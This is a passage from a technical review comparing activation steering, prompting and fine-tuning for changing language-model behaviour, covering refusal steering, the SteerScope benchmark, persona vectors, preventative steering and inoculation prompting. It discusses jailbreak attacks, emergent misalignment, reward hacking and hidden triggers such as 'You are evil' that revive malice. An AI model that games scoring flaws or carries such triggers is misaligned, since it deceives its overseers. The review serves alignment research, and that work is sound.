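How much KL-then-steer helps depends on the attack. Reducing the templates' success rate to about 17.6% lowered the MT-Bench score by 1.86 points with ordinary steering and by 0.10 with KL-then-steer. Reducing the success rate of prefilling to 74% with KL-then-steer lowered the score by 1.36 points, so the method prevented only about a quarter of the damage. Steering against flattery also did less damage to the same trained model than to the original, so a developer might need to train only once for several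 kinds of steering.

A classifier offered a similar benefit without retraining. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, classified every MT-Bench conversation as safe, so a system that steered the model only on flagged prompts would not affect any of them. Stickland and colleagues found that ordinary steering with this classifier performed about as well as KL-then-steer without one. But the classifier has 8 billion parameters, so running it roughly doubles the memory required.

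### Steering and fine-tuning on the same model

The fine-tuned model in the table allows a nearly matched comparison with steering. Stickland and colleagues trained it with direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. Half of the training data was the set of replies they had used to compute the steering vector. Prefilling succeeded on 74% of requests under strong steering and 78% after fine-tuning, a difference of two requests out of 50. Steering lowered the MT-Bench score by 1.86 points, while fine-tuning lowered it by 0.10 and also did better against the templates.

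That result clearly favours fine-tuning, but some of its advantage may come from the other half of the training data, ordinary conversations in which GPT-4's answers were the preferred ones. GPT-4 also marks MT-Bench, so learning its style could have raised the score and hidden some damage. The experiment matched the methods on attack success rather than refusal rate, and it didn't measure over-refusal separately. This matters because the researchers read the answers produced under the cautious system prompts and found that the low scores came from refusing too many harmless requests.

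The Phi-3 Mini and s1.1-32B results can't be ranked against each other. Phi-3 Mini is a small chat model that already refused most plainly harmful requests, and it got worse at school arithmetic and general knowledge. The s1.1-32B model is much larger, had lost most of its safety training, and became less accurate on far harder problems. Also, one team measured safety by counting refusals and the other by counting harmful answers.

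Both sets of figures show that greatly increasing refusals can ruin a model's reasoning. A developer who fine-tunes can add mathematics problems and harmless requests to the training data, and the *SAVeR²* results suggest that this removes much of the damage. A fixed steering vector can't be corrected this way, because it pushes in the same direction whatever the input. The two approaches that most reduced its side effects, a classifier and KL-then-steer, both required training a model on examples of ordinary requests, which is much of the work that steering was supposed to avoid.

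## Steering against prompting and fine-tuning on the same tasks

Few of the refusal experiments in the previous section tested both steering and fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues ran 23 methods on the same two models, the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. Nineteen are forms of activation steering. The other four are two prompting methods, full fine-tuning, and LoRA, which trains only small add-on matrices. Their test suite, SteerScope, measures far more side effects than earlier comparisons.

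### The task and the side-effect score

Each method had to make the model bring a particular concept into its answers, whatever the user had asked. Yang and colleagues took 500 concepts from a list of labels for SAE features in Gemma 2. For each concept, a DeepSeek model wrote 72 pairs of answers, with one answer expressing the concept and the other avoiding it. Most of the steering methods learned from both kinds of answer, while LoRA and fine-tuning learned only from those with the concept. The main prompting method needed no examples. A language model turned the concept into a short instruction, which the researchers put before the user's question.

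GPT-4o mini gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for how clearly it expressed the concept, how relevant it was to the user's question and how fluent it was. The target effect is the rise in the concept score. Nine other measures covered knowledge, language understanding, easy mathematics, following precise instructions, truthfulness, two forms of social bias, jailbreak success and false refusals.

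To combine all eleven, the researchers divided each loss by the range of its scale and took the average:

S = (1/11) Σ (score before − score after) / range

For measures where a lower score is better, such as jailbreak success, they reversed the subtraction. Suppose relevance falls from 1.9 to 1.5 on its two-point scale, MMLU falls from 70% to 60%, and nothing else changes. The losses are 0.2 and 0.1, so S is 0.3/11, or about 0.03.

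A model can therefore have a low S despite a serious problem. If it went from solving every mathematics problem to solving none, S would rise by only 0.09, and an improvement elsewhere could cancel that increase.

Most steering methods have an adjustable strength, and the researchers tried up to 14 settings for each. Plotting S against the target effect gives a curve for each of these methods and a single point for each prompt.

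### Prompting against the steering curves

In both models, every activation method with a larger target effect than prompting also had larger side effects. The best known of these, A-PSR, raised the concept score by 1.20 points in the smaller model and 1.30 in the larger one, with side-effect scores of 0.11 and 0.12. Someone who needs a stronger effect than a prompt can produce might still choose it. For most adjustable methods, side effects grew with the target effect.

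The result could depend on giving all eleven measures equal weight. A developer of a mathematics tutor, for example, might care more about arithmetic than about social bias. Yang and colleagues therefore drew a million random sets of weights from each of three distributions. For each set, they checked whether any other method, at any strength, beat prompting on both target effect and side effects. The table shows how often no method did.

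| How the weights fell | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Close to equal | 100% | 100% |
| Uniform over all possible weightings | 99.83% | 99.92% |
| Mostly on a few measures | 88.61% | 92.07% |

Prompting reliably keeps its position when a broad range of abilities matters. If only one or two matter, there is roughly a one-in-ten chance that another method would have been better on both counts. The choice of measures can also change how the other methods rank. The clearest case was ranking by false refusals, which gave an order with little or no resemblance to most of the other rankings.

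The reweighting test can't correct for weaknesses in the measures. Five of the eleven only compare the probabilities the model assigns to listed answers, so they could miss damage to its writing. The mathematics problems came from the easiest level of their benchmark. However, the comparison gave steering one advantage, since an adjustable method had up to 14 chances to beat prompting's single result.

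### A steering method that copies prompts

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) developed A-PSR in *Steer Like the LLM* by examining how a prompt changes a model's activations. They ran a model on the same answer with and without a steering instruction and subtracted one set of activations from the other. In a Llama model told to flatter the user, the difference was large at some tokens and almost zero at others. Ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token, so it also disturbs many tokens that a prompt would barely change.

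A-PSR learns how hard to push at each token:

x' = x + a g(x) z, with g(x) = max(0, w·x + b)

Here z is the steering direction and a is the overall strength. The vector w and the number b determine how strongly each token is steered. If w·x + b is −0.5, then g(x) is zero and the activation does not change. If w·x + b is 2, the activation moves by 2a along z. Each layer has its own z, w and b.

Training adjusts these values so that the steered activations resemble those produced by the prompt. Another version makes the prompted answers more probable without requiring the activations to match. In either case, researchers can leave out answers where the prompt failed, so the trained method could in principle do better than the prompt.

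A-PSR therefore takes more work to set up than a prompt, because someone must write a prompt that works, generate answers with it and train the steering parameters. Once trained, it needs no instruction in the model's input. Heyman and Vandeputte note that an attacker can override such instructions with text of their own (prompt injection).

### Loss per unit of gain

Yang and colleagues also published separate scores for concept expression, relevance and fluency on a set of ordinary English requests. Adding the losses in relevance and fluency, then dividing by the gain in concept expression, gives a simple measure of each method's side effects relative to its intended effect. For prompting in the 2B model, this ratio is (0.111 + 0.014)/0.957, or 0.13. The last two columns of the table give the ratio for every method.

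| Method | Concept gain, 2B | Relevance loss, 2B | Fluency loss, 2B | Loss per unit of gain, 2B | Loss per unit of gain, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.957 | 0.111 | 0.014 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| LoRA | 1.078 | 0.304 | 0.028 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.173 | 0.685 | 0.096 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| A-PSR | 1.312 | 0.484 | 0.068 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Difference of means | 0.314 | 0.265 | 0.260 | 1.67 | 1.13 |

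Prompting did the least collateral damage in both models. Steering with A-PSR did less damage than full fine-tuning in both models, while steering with a difference of means did more. LoRA did less damage than A-PSR in the smaller model but more in the larger one.

As the opening section showed, a ratio can mislead when methods differ in target effect, but some of these comparisons don't need one. In both models, A-PSR had a larger target effect and smaller losses than full fine-tuning. In the 2B model, the difference of means produced a third of the gain and four times the losses of prompting.

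In the 2B model, A-PSR gained 0.355 more than prompting but also lost 0.427 more. That is a loss of 1.20 for each extra unit of gain, about nine times the loss per unit of gain from prompting.

Prompting's low loss in the table depends on having a good prompt. Another prompt tested was a fixed sentence that told the model to use content related to the concept even if the answer made no sense. Its loss per unit of gain was 0.42 in the 2B model, the same as A-PSR's, and 0.34 in the 9B model, higher than A-PSR's.

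The fine-tuning figures are the least certain. To save computation, the researchers fine-tuned on only 20 concepts. The table's results for full fine-tuning come from 13 of these in the 2B model and 15 in the 9B model, compared with 50 for every other method. LoRA's results may also reflect its training settings, since its learning rate was more than five times as high in the 9B model as in the 2B model. The researchers also ran LoRA at only one strength, although they could have scaled its add-on matrices after training.

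The training data could explain some of the lost relevance. SteerScope generates examples with the same instructions as *AxBench* (2025), an earlier benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues. Under these instructions, the writer must relate each answer to the concept "even if the overall meaning is not fully coherent". A model fine-tuned on such answers will learn to give off-topic answers. Neither LoRA nor full fine-tuning used the ordinary answer in each pair, so nothing in their training penalised this. Refusal fine-tuning has a similar weakness when the training data contains only refusals.

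### Larger losses in other languages

Yang and colleagues computed their directions and trained their models on English, then repeated the test on requests translated into Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. They measured each loss against the unsteered model in the same language, so the results don't just reflect weaker ability in a language such as Korean.

| Gemma 2 2B | Concept gain, English → other languages | Relevance loss, English → other languages |
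|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.957 → 1.029 | 0.111 → 0.197 |
| LoRA | 1.078 → 1.120 | 0.304 → 0.475 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.173 → 0.877 | 0.685 → 0.686 |
| A-PSR | 1.312 → 1.339 | 0.484 → 0.585 |
| Difference of means | 0.314 → 0.309 | 0.265 → 0.606 |

Steering with the difference of means had almost the same target effect in the other languages as in English, but the losses in relevance and fluency more than doubled. Of the 13 methods that worked reasonably well in English, 11 reduced relevance more in the other languages and nine reduced fluency more. A developer who tested a steered model only in English could therefore predict its target effect in other languages correctly but badly underestimate the damage.

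Full fine-tuning failed differently, in that its relevance loss was about the same but its effect on the target was smaller. Prompting's losses also increased but remained the smallest in the table.

### Why AxBench can favour steering

*AxBench* also compared steering, prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts, but measured only relevance and fluency as side effects. It combines these with concept expression in one score:

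3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

where C, I and F are the scores for the concept, relevance and fluency. If any of them is zero, the combined score is zero. Heyman and Vandeputte cite *AxBench* among the studies in which steering methods struggled to outperform prompting, and report that their own methods compare favourably with it on this benchmark.

Yang and colleagues reproduced that advantage. On the English requests, A-PSR raised the combined score by 0.95 in the 2B model and 1.18 in the 9B model, while prompting raised it by 0.84 and 1.03. A-PSR reduced relevance and fluency more than prompting did in both models, but its stronger expression of the concept outweighed those losses in the combined score.

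By a rough calculation, A-PSR lowered scores in the 9B model by an average of 13 percentage points on the nine measures that *AxBench* doesn't cover. Its relevance and fluency losses were 0.198 and 0.104 points on a two-point range, or 0.099 and 0.052 after dividing by that range. Its average loss over all eleven measures was 0.12, which makes a total of about 1.32. Subtracting the relevance and fluency losses leaves 1.17, or 0.13 for each of the other nine. These figures come from somewhat different sets of requests and concepts, so the result is only approximate, but it means that the table of losses above makes A-PSR look much less harmful than it was.

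A-PSR's advantage on the combined score also depends on having enough training data. With 24 labelled answers per concept instead of 144, it scored below prompting in both models.

Small differences in the concept, relevance and fluency scores deserve little weight, because human raters often disagreed when scoring the same answers. *AxBench* compared its automatic judge with five people, each of whom rated 30 answers. The judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with theirs, close to the 0.57 between one person and another, so the judge was about as reliable as a typical rater.

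*AxBench* also reported poor results for SAE features, and SteerScope found much the same. Steering one feature with a matching label raised the concept score by only 0.16 points in the 2B model and 0.20 in the 9B model, even though the concepts came from a list of SAE labels. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that *AxBench* understated how well SAE features can steer. When they used labelled examples to select and relabel the features, SAE steering came close to LoRA's score on the benchmark. This supports the earlier evidence from Claude that a feature's label can be a poor guide to the effect of steering it. However, a better *AxBench* score doesn't show how steering affects mathematics or safety.

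### Steering and prompting together

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, tested steering, prompting and the two together as ways to change a summary's topic, sentiment, toxicity or reading difficulty. Their 13 models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, had 0.6 to 70 billion parameters and summarized chats, news articles and scientific papers. The steering vectors were differences of means computed from short example texts, about 100 pairs for most properties. The prompts added a phrase to the summary request, such as one asking for simple language.

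In the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, steering could change sentiment more than prompting did. On a scale from −1 to 1, the sentiment of ordinary news summaries averaged −0.08. Asking for a positive summary raised this to 0.27, while steering raised it to 0.20 at a strength of 1 and 0.79 at a strength of 2. In larger models, the two methods were about equally effective.

Prompting had little effect on summary quality, but strong steering made models repeat themselves and invent facts. Braun and colleagues had GPT-5 mini score a sample of summaries from 0 to 1. The sample appears to come from steering for reading difficulty.

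| Steering strength | Faithfulness to the source | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 1.5 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.45 |

If sentiment steering behaves similarly, steering hard enough to match the prompt would do little damage, and most of the damage would come from steering harder than that. Sentiment steering could do more damage, though, because Braun and colleagues found that it caused more invented facts than steering for reading difficulty.

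One example used a news article about criticism of the airline Finnair after the crash of flight MH17. When steered towards positive sentiment at a strength of 1.5, the small Llama model wrote that Finnair had been praised for reassuring its passengers. It also wrote that Finnair had expressed sympathy for Singapore Airlines, although the aircraft belonged to Malaysia Airlines. The text was mostly fluent, so a fluency score alone wouldn't have revealed these errors.

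Combining prompting with steering gave stronger control at lower steering strengths. In a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, a prompt plus steering at 0.5 changed sentiment about as much as steering alone did at 1.5. The combination did more damage than steering alone at the same strength, especially above 1, but it could reach the desired effect before the damage became severe. Adding a prompt to Auto Steer had also recovered some of the accuracy lost to steering.

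Braun and colleagues also tried skipping tokens whose activations already lay further in the intended direction than the average positive example. This reduced the damage but weakened the target effect. They compared it only with steering every token at full strength, so steering every token less strongly might have worked as well.

The finding that steering can control a small model more strongly than prompting seems to conflict with SteerScope, where steering with the difference of means had only a third of prompting's effect. One reason may be that Braun and colleagues prompted with a mild phrase, whereas SteerScope instructed the model to mention the concept even when it seemed out of place. The targets also differed, since sentiment can affect the wording of every sentence, while many of SteerScope's concepts are narrow topics. Braun and colleagues conclude that steering works best for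 broad properties such as style and sentiment, and that prompting remains better for complex or specific instructions.

### Reports of little damage

Other studies report much smaller side effects. In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen (2025) changed refusals by rotating activations instead of adding a vector to them. They point out that modern language models rescale each activation to a standard size before every attention and MLP step, so its direction matters more than its length. Activations also tend to grow from layer to layer, which makes it hard to choose a fixed vector to add.

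Their method rotates the part of the activation that lies in a chosen plane. One axis of the plane is the refusal direction. If that part has length ρ, rotating it to an angle φ gives

(ρ cos φ, ρ sin φ)

Suppose an activation is (3, 4), with length 5, and the first axis is the target direction. Rotating it to 0° gives (5, 0), the strongest possible expression of the target at that length, and rotating it to 180° gives (−5, 0). Adding 10 along the target direction would produce (13, 4), which is almost three times as long as the original. Rotation avoids activations of unusual length and doesn't affect any direction at right angles to the plane of rotation.

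Rotation doesn't solve the problem of overlap within the plane. For example, the reading along the useful direction u = (0.6, 0.8) from the opening section falls from 5 to 3 after rotation to 0°. Vu and Nguyen also offer an adaptive version that rotates only activations already pointing towards the target behaviour.

They tested models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and report strong control over refusals with minimal loss of general ability. They measured that loss on six benchmarks with 100 questions each. An accuracy score of 60% on 100 questions is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so these tests could easily miss a moderate loss. Refusal may also be easier to steer than most behaviours, as Dang and Ngo argued.

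SteerScope tested a different rotation method, Spherical Steering. In the 2B model, it raised concept expression by only 0.083 points and lowered relevance by 0.155 and fluency by 0.226. This shows that keeping an activation's length constant doesn't by itself prevent such losses, though it doesn't refute Vu and Nguyen's results for refusal.

Steering has practical advantages that a side-effect score doesn't measure. Ostermann and colleagues emphasise that users can switch it off or change its strength without retraining the model. This is an advantage over full fine-tuning, which is hard to undo. Prompts are just as easy to remove, so steering's advantage over prompting is fine control of strength. For example, an application could let users adjust the tone of its answers with a slider, provided that the developer limits the slider to settings that do little damage.

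### How far SteerScope's result extends

Both of SteerScope's models come from the same 2024 family and are small by current standards. Braun and colleagues found that larger models tolerate steering better, but that prompting improves even more with size. If this holds for newer models, steering may do less harm in them but still not overtake prompting.

Layer depth also complicates the comparison between the 2B and 9B models. Yang and colleagues applied all single-layer methods at layer 20, which is about three-quarters of the way through the smaller model but only halfway through the larger one. The difference of means may have done less damage in the 9B model because they applied it at a shallower relative depth, not because the model is larger.

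The task probably favours prompting, since a model trained to follow instructions can easily mention a topic on request. Most of the edits in the earlier sections had a different purpose, such as removing a behaviour or changing how often it occurs. Prompting had mixed results for those purposes, matching ITI on truthfulness in LLaMA but adding far fewer refusals of unsafe requests than feature clamping in Phi-3 Mini. Yang and colleagues measured refusals only as a side effect of inserting concepts, so SteerScope can't show which method would remove an unwanted behaviour with the least collateral damage.

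## Suppressing bad traits during and after fine-tuning

Developers often find that a model has picked up a bad trait while learning something else. For example, fine-tuning a model on insecure code or bad medical advice can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. A developer can cancel the trait after training, prevent it during training, or remove the flawed examples before training. Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Chen, Arditi and colleagues, uses the same internal directions for all three.

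### Finding a trait's direction

A persona vector is a difference of means for a character trait such as evil, sycophancy (flattery) or hallucination (making things up). Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, describe how they carried out the procedure for their own experiments:

1. A language model writes five pairs of system prompts and 50 questions likely to bring out the trait. One prompt in each pair asks for the trait and the other for its opposite.
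2. The model under study answers every question ten times under each prompt, which makes 5,000 answers.
3. A judge scores the answers from 0 to 100. The researchers keep a pair of answers only if one clearly shows the trait, the other doesn't, and both are coherent.
4. They average the activations over the tokens of the answers they kept, subtract one group's average from the other's, and average the results from the five prompt pairs.

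The third step ensures that the vector comes from answers that show the trait, but the method works less well for traits a model won't display on request. When Riché and colleagues tried the method on three such traits, no pairs passed the filter, so they kept the pairs with the largest difference in score.

Fine-tuning on flawed data moves a model along these vectors. The size of the move is

v · (average activation after training − average activation before)

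Chen, Arditi and colleagues found that models that moved further also showed more of the trait. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that displayed sycophancy or hallucination, and the models' scores for the trait rose from 4–34% to 89–100%.

### Why adding a bad trait can leave a better model

The obvious remedy is to subtract the persona vector while the fine-tuned model runs. Preventative steering instead adds the vector during training and stops adding it when training ends. A simplified calculation shows why making a model more evil during training can make it less evil later.

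Let b be the model's reading along the trait direction before training, and T the reading that best fits the flawed data. Steering adds a, and training changes the weights so that they add w. Training moves the total, b + w + a, towards T. If it gets there, then

w = T − b − a

Removing the vector after training leaves b + w, which equals T − a.

Suppose b is 1 and T is 5. In ordinary fine-tuning a is 0, so the weights learn to add 4 and the final reading is 5. Now suppose steering adds 4 from the start:

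1. The reading is already 5, so the model finds the bad trait in the data unsurprising.
2. Changing the weights along this direction would no longer reduce the loss, so training leaves them alone.
3. Training still changes the weights to fit whatever the vector doesn't supply, such as medical vocabulary.
4. Removing the vector returns the reading to 1, where it was before training.

If steering adds 6 during training, the weights learn to add −2, and the reading once steering is removed is −1, lower than before training. A similar overshoot seems to occur in practice. *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (Chen and Arditi, 2025) applied the method while fine-tuning on ordinary medical answers and on answers the model had written itself, neither of which causes bad traits. Sycophancy and hallucination fell from their original levels to about zero, probably because the weights had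 learned to cancel the steering. MMLU accuracy barely changed.

Subtracting the vector at run time also gives a reading of T − a, so this calculation can't explain why the two methods would differ in their side effects. They would probably differ because run-time subtraction changes activations on every input, including exam questions where training never raised the trait, while a model trained with preventative steering runs without steering.

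### Learning facts without learning to make things up

Chen and Arditi compared the two methods on a task where the wanted and unwanted lessons are hard to separate. Teaching a model new facts can also teach it to hallucinate, because true facts that are new to the model resemble hallucinations. Before training, it had no basis for stating either.

Another model wrote 1,000 facts about events after Qwen 2.5 7B's training data ended, and each was rephrased as 20 short conversations. Before fine-tuning, Qwen answered about 6% of questions about these facts correctly, since some of the events were easy to guess. Fine-tuning on the conversations raised this to 93% but made the model hallucinate more.

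Both forms of steering could bring hallucination back to its original score of about 20 out of 100. At the strengths needed for this, accuracy on the new facts fell by 56 points to 37% with run-time subtraction, and by 14 points to 79% with preventative steering. Subtraction also substantially lowered MMLU accuracy, while preventative steering preserved it at every strength tested.

The comparison is fair because both methods reduced hallucination to the same level. The large loss under subtraction makes sense if the vector partly represents a tendency to state unfamiliar things, since the model needs some of that tendency to recall the new facts. But the experiment covers one model and compares only the two forms of steering, so it doesn't show whether changing the prompts or the data would have worked better.

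### A disputed cost in general knowledge

Anthropic reported in its summary of the original work that preventative steering caused little or no loss on MMLU. A commenter in the public discussion of the paper disputed this for the evil trait. By their reading of the plots, a steering strength of 1.0 lowered the evil score from about 90% to 50% but also lowered MMLU accuracy from about 58% to 50%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model would have lost about a quarter of its advantage over guessing, while its evil score fell by less than half.

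Later MMLU results are better but don't resolve this objection. Tang and colleagues found that accuracy varied by at most 2.1 points as they increased the strength of preventative steering, but they didn't test the evil trait. Their steering also left much of each trait in place. At the highest strength, the hallucination score was still between 70% and 95%, so MMLU accuracy may have held up partly because the intervention was weak.

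Chen and Arditi did fully reverse the rise in hallucination without a loss on MMLU. One reason may be that they steered every layer, whereas Tang and colleagues steered one. However, Chen and Arditi's results for evil come from harmless training data, where the trait was already close to zero. A developer who wants to prevent evil should therefore measure the loss of knowledge at the steering strength that removes the trait, rather than assume the hallucination result carries over.

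### Changes in refusal

MMLU doesn't measure safety, so Tang and colleagues also tested their models on harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. The table shows how often the models complied without steering and at the highest strength of preventative steering, and how much of the trait remained at that strength.

| Model | Trait in training data | Harmful requests that succeeded | Trait score at highest strength |
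|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Hallucination | 72.3% → 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hallucination | 61.0% → 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Hallucination | 91.2% → 6.3% | 70.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Sycophancy | 20% → 14% | 59.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophancy | 8.2% → 11.9% | 27.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Sycophancy | 48% → 48% | 76.4% |

Steering with the hallucination vector changed refusal much more than hallucination. Most of the safety gain came at low strengths, where the hallucination score was still above 96%. Models fine-tuned on hallucinations complied with far more harmful requests than those fine-tuned on flattery, so Tang and colleagues suggest that the steering may mostly have counteracted damage from the training data. If the vector also encodes some willingness to comply, adding it during training would keep that willingness out of the weights. This would explain the safer behaviour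 but not the continued hallucination.

With the sycophancy vector, the direction of the safety change depended on the test. Llama complied with more HarmBench requests but fewer of XSTest's unsafe prompts. In the larger Qwen model, compliance on HarmBench did not change, but compliance with XSTest's unsafe prompts rose from 42% to 59%, an increase that testing on HarmBench alone would have missed. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

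Tang and colleagues also subtracted the vectors at run time, which pushed every trait score below 6%. In most cases the text stayed coherent, but for hallucination in Llama, coherence fell to 40% at the highest strength. These scores can't be compared with those for preventative steering, because the run-time tests used the original models, which had never learned the traits from flawed data.

### Screening the training data

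A developer who could find the flawed examples before training would not need to steer. Persona vectors can be used to look for them. The developer runs each training answer through the original model, measures how far the model's activations lie along the vector, and removes the answers that score highest. Some questions produce high scores whatever the answer, so *Persona Vectors* uses the model's own answer to the same question as a baseline.

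Even if such a ranking separates good data from bad, that isn't enough to show that it works. *Concept Influence* (2026) tests this more directly, using datasets where half the examples contain faults such as security holes or arithmetic mistakes. It ranks the examples by estimated influence, filters out the most influential, retrains the model and measures how evil and sycophantic the model becomes.

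Screening can only catch traits that someone has thought to look for. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) compared two sets of documents that taught a model the same false facts in different ways, using eight persona vectors. Only sycophancy distinguished the two sets for every fact. Differences in evil and callousness were often the opposite of what one would expect, and overconfidence and hallucination showed almost no difference. The vectors worked well on held-out examples of their own traits, so badly computed directions alone don't explain the failure.

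Removing training examples also removes whatever else the model would have learned from them. In Chen and Arditi's experiment, a filter based on the hallucination vector might well have discarded the new facts, because they resembled hallucinations. The same problem arises whenever every example teaches something useful along with something bad. Rewriting the answers can separate the two, as Riché and colleagues did to create a clean reference dataset, but this requires knowing what to rewrite.

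### Ablating concepts during fine-tuning

Preventative steering supplies a trait during fine-tuning so that the model doesn't have to learn it. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), developed by Casademunt and colleagues in 2025, instead makes the trait's directions unavailable. It compares the model's activations before and after an ordinary fine-tuning run and breaks the differences into a few main directions. A person or a language model then reads the texts that most strongly activate each direction and picks out the directions that represent something unwanted.

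The developer then repeats the fine-tuning with those directions ablated:

x' = x − QQᵀx

The columns of Q are the chosen directions, which are orthogonal and have length one. With a single direction, this is the same formula as for directional ablation. Gradients are computed with the ablation in place, so changing the weights to write along these directions does not reduce the loss. Training has to fit the data some other way, and the developer removes the ablation once training ends.

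An experiment in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports keeping training away from bad directions. An ordinary fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. Holding a set of persona directions out of the training reduced this to about zero, while holding out matched random directions made no difference. After a second pass through the data, the rates were 0.024% with the persona directions held out and 25.3% without. Ablating the directions only at run time was less effective, which suggests that by then the model had also learned the behaviour in other ways.

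CAFT has had weaker results elsewhere. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) used it to reduce biases that narrow training had left in three models. The biases shrank modestly but remained substantial in all three. Riché and colleagues also found that, on average, CAFT gave a worse trade-off between learning the wanted trait and avoiding the unwanted one than preventative steering did. However, they got the directions to ablate from a separate model trained on the unwanted trait, and the original method might have chosen better ones.

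### Inoculation prompting

A developer can get a similar effect to preventative steering without looking inside the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) add a system prompt requesting the unwanted trait to the training examples, then leave it out when the model is used. The prompt serves the same purpose as the added vector. It makes the trait expected, so there is less pressure during training to make the trait part of the model's general behaviour.

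In one experiment, Qwen 2.5 7B was fine-tuned on answers in capitalised Spanish, under a system prompt that told it to respond in Spanish. Afterwards, the model wrote capitalised English 75% of the time when a neutral prompt asked it to be concise, although the fine-tuning data contained no English answers. Without the request to be concise, it did so 35% of the time, so the result depends heavily on the wording of later prompts.

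The method also worked against emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on three datasets: insecure code, answers that exploit flaws in how a task is scored, and odd tastes in art and music. When the training data included the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", the models largely avoided becoming malicious in general, but they still learned the specific behaviour in the data, such as writing insecure code. Riché and colleagues cite work at Anthropic in which inoculation reduced misalignment from exploiting scoring flaws by 75 to 90% in the company's own reinforcement learning.

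Models trained on insecure code scored about as well on the knowledge tests MMLU and GPQA with inoculation as without it, although both did somewhat worse than the original model. The inoculated models gave slightly more harmful answers on a jailbreak test, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) likewise found that models trained by reinforcement learning followed instructions about equally well with and without the inoculation prompt.

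Inoculation can also suppress a trait the developer wants. When Tan and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against Spanish, the model ended up using capitals less reliably. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) discusses another case where a wanted trait was lost, and proposes treating different parts of the training data differently.

Hidden triggers are a more serious side effect, and a test with ordinary prompts would miss them. A model inoculated against malice behaved normally by default but became malicious again under the prompt "You are evil", and to some extent even under "You write secure code". Riché and colleagues found that prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, or merely shared its keywords or sentence structure, could bring the trait back.

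### Choosing between a vector and a prompt

Riché and colleagues compared inoculation prompting with preventative steering in nine experiments, using models from five families. Each dataset combined a wanted trait with an unwanted one, such as answering in French and recommending dangerous sports. On average, inoculation prompting retained more of the wanted trait, while preventative steering removed more of the unwanted one. The results varied so much between experiments that neither method is a safe general choice.

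An inoculation prompt works only if it can bring out the trait. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that prompts that elicited more of the bad behaviour before training left less of it afterwards. A developer can therefore compare prompts without training a model for each. In the three experiments where prompts failed to elicit the trait (a cipher the model didn't know, hate speech, and flattery in a model not trained to follow instructions), inoculation was among the least effective methods. Preventative steering worked in two of them.

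In their own method, Riché and colleagues replace the prompt or vector with a small set of add-on weights, first trained to produce the unwanted trait. They attach these weights during fine-tuning and discard them afterwards. The simplest version removed unwanted traits more thoroughly than prompting and created far fewer hidden triggers, but retained less of the wanted trait. Random add-on weights of the same size did no better than ordinary fine-tuning, so the benefit doesn't come from disturbing the training. The method's average gains over preventative steering and prompting are uncertain because the confidence intervals are wide.

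### Steering only the tokens that need it

Developers can't always retrain a model, and a bad trait may not appear until after release. Several methods from 2026 try to reduce the damage from run-time steering by leaving most tokens alone. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish activations in good answers from those in bad ones, then steer only the tokens whose activations fall on the bad side.

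Let p be a token's reading along the good direction, m the boundary, and s a typical reading for good answers. If p is below m, one method moves the reading to s, and the other reflects it across m, to 2m − p at normal strength. The table compares both methods with adding 4 to every token's reading, using invented readings with m = 2 and s = 4.

| Original reading (invented) | Add 4 everywhere | Move to target | Reflect |
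|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| −2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

Uniform steering unnecessarily changes the first token, while both selective methods leave it unchanged. Reflection also changes the second token, which is just below the boundary, less than it changes the third.

Herbster and colleagues tested the three methods on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B, using system prompts that told the models to be dishonest or dismissive. All three restored much of the lost honesty and compassion. Uniform steering lowered scores on MMLU and two tests of general answer quality, and made the models repeat themselves more in long conversations. Reflection had the smallest effect on both scores and repetition. Moving tokens to a target did nearly as well, except in the case from the opening section, where steering Llama towards honesty also changed neutral text and lowered benchmark scores.

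The honesty direction also worked on a model that fine-tuning had misaligned. Training Llama on risky financial advice lowered its score on MASK, an honesty test, from 56.3% to 46.2%. Selective steering raised the score to 79.4% with the target method and 74.6% with reflection. Both are well above the original model's score, so steering did more than reverse the drop caused by fine-tuning.

Activation capping applies a similar idea to traits that have become too strong. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) gives the formula as

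x' = x − max(0, v·x − τ) v

where τ is the highest reading allowed. With a cap of 4, a reading of 3 stays at 3 and a reading of 7 falls to 4. A lower cap suppresses the trait more strongly but changes more tokens. The same operation can also enforce a minimum, as Lu and colleagues (2026) do in *The Assistant Axis* to stop a model from drifting away from its usual assistant character.

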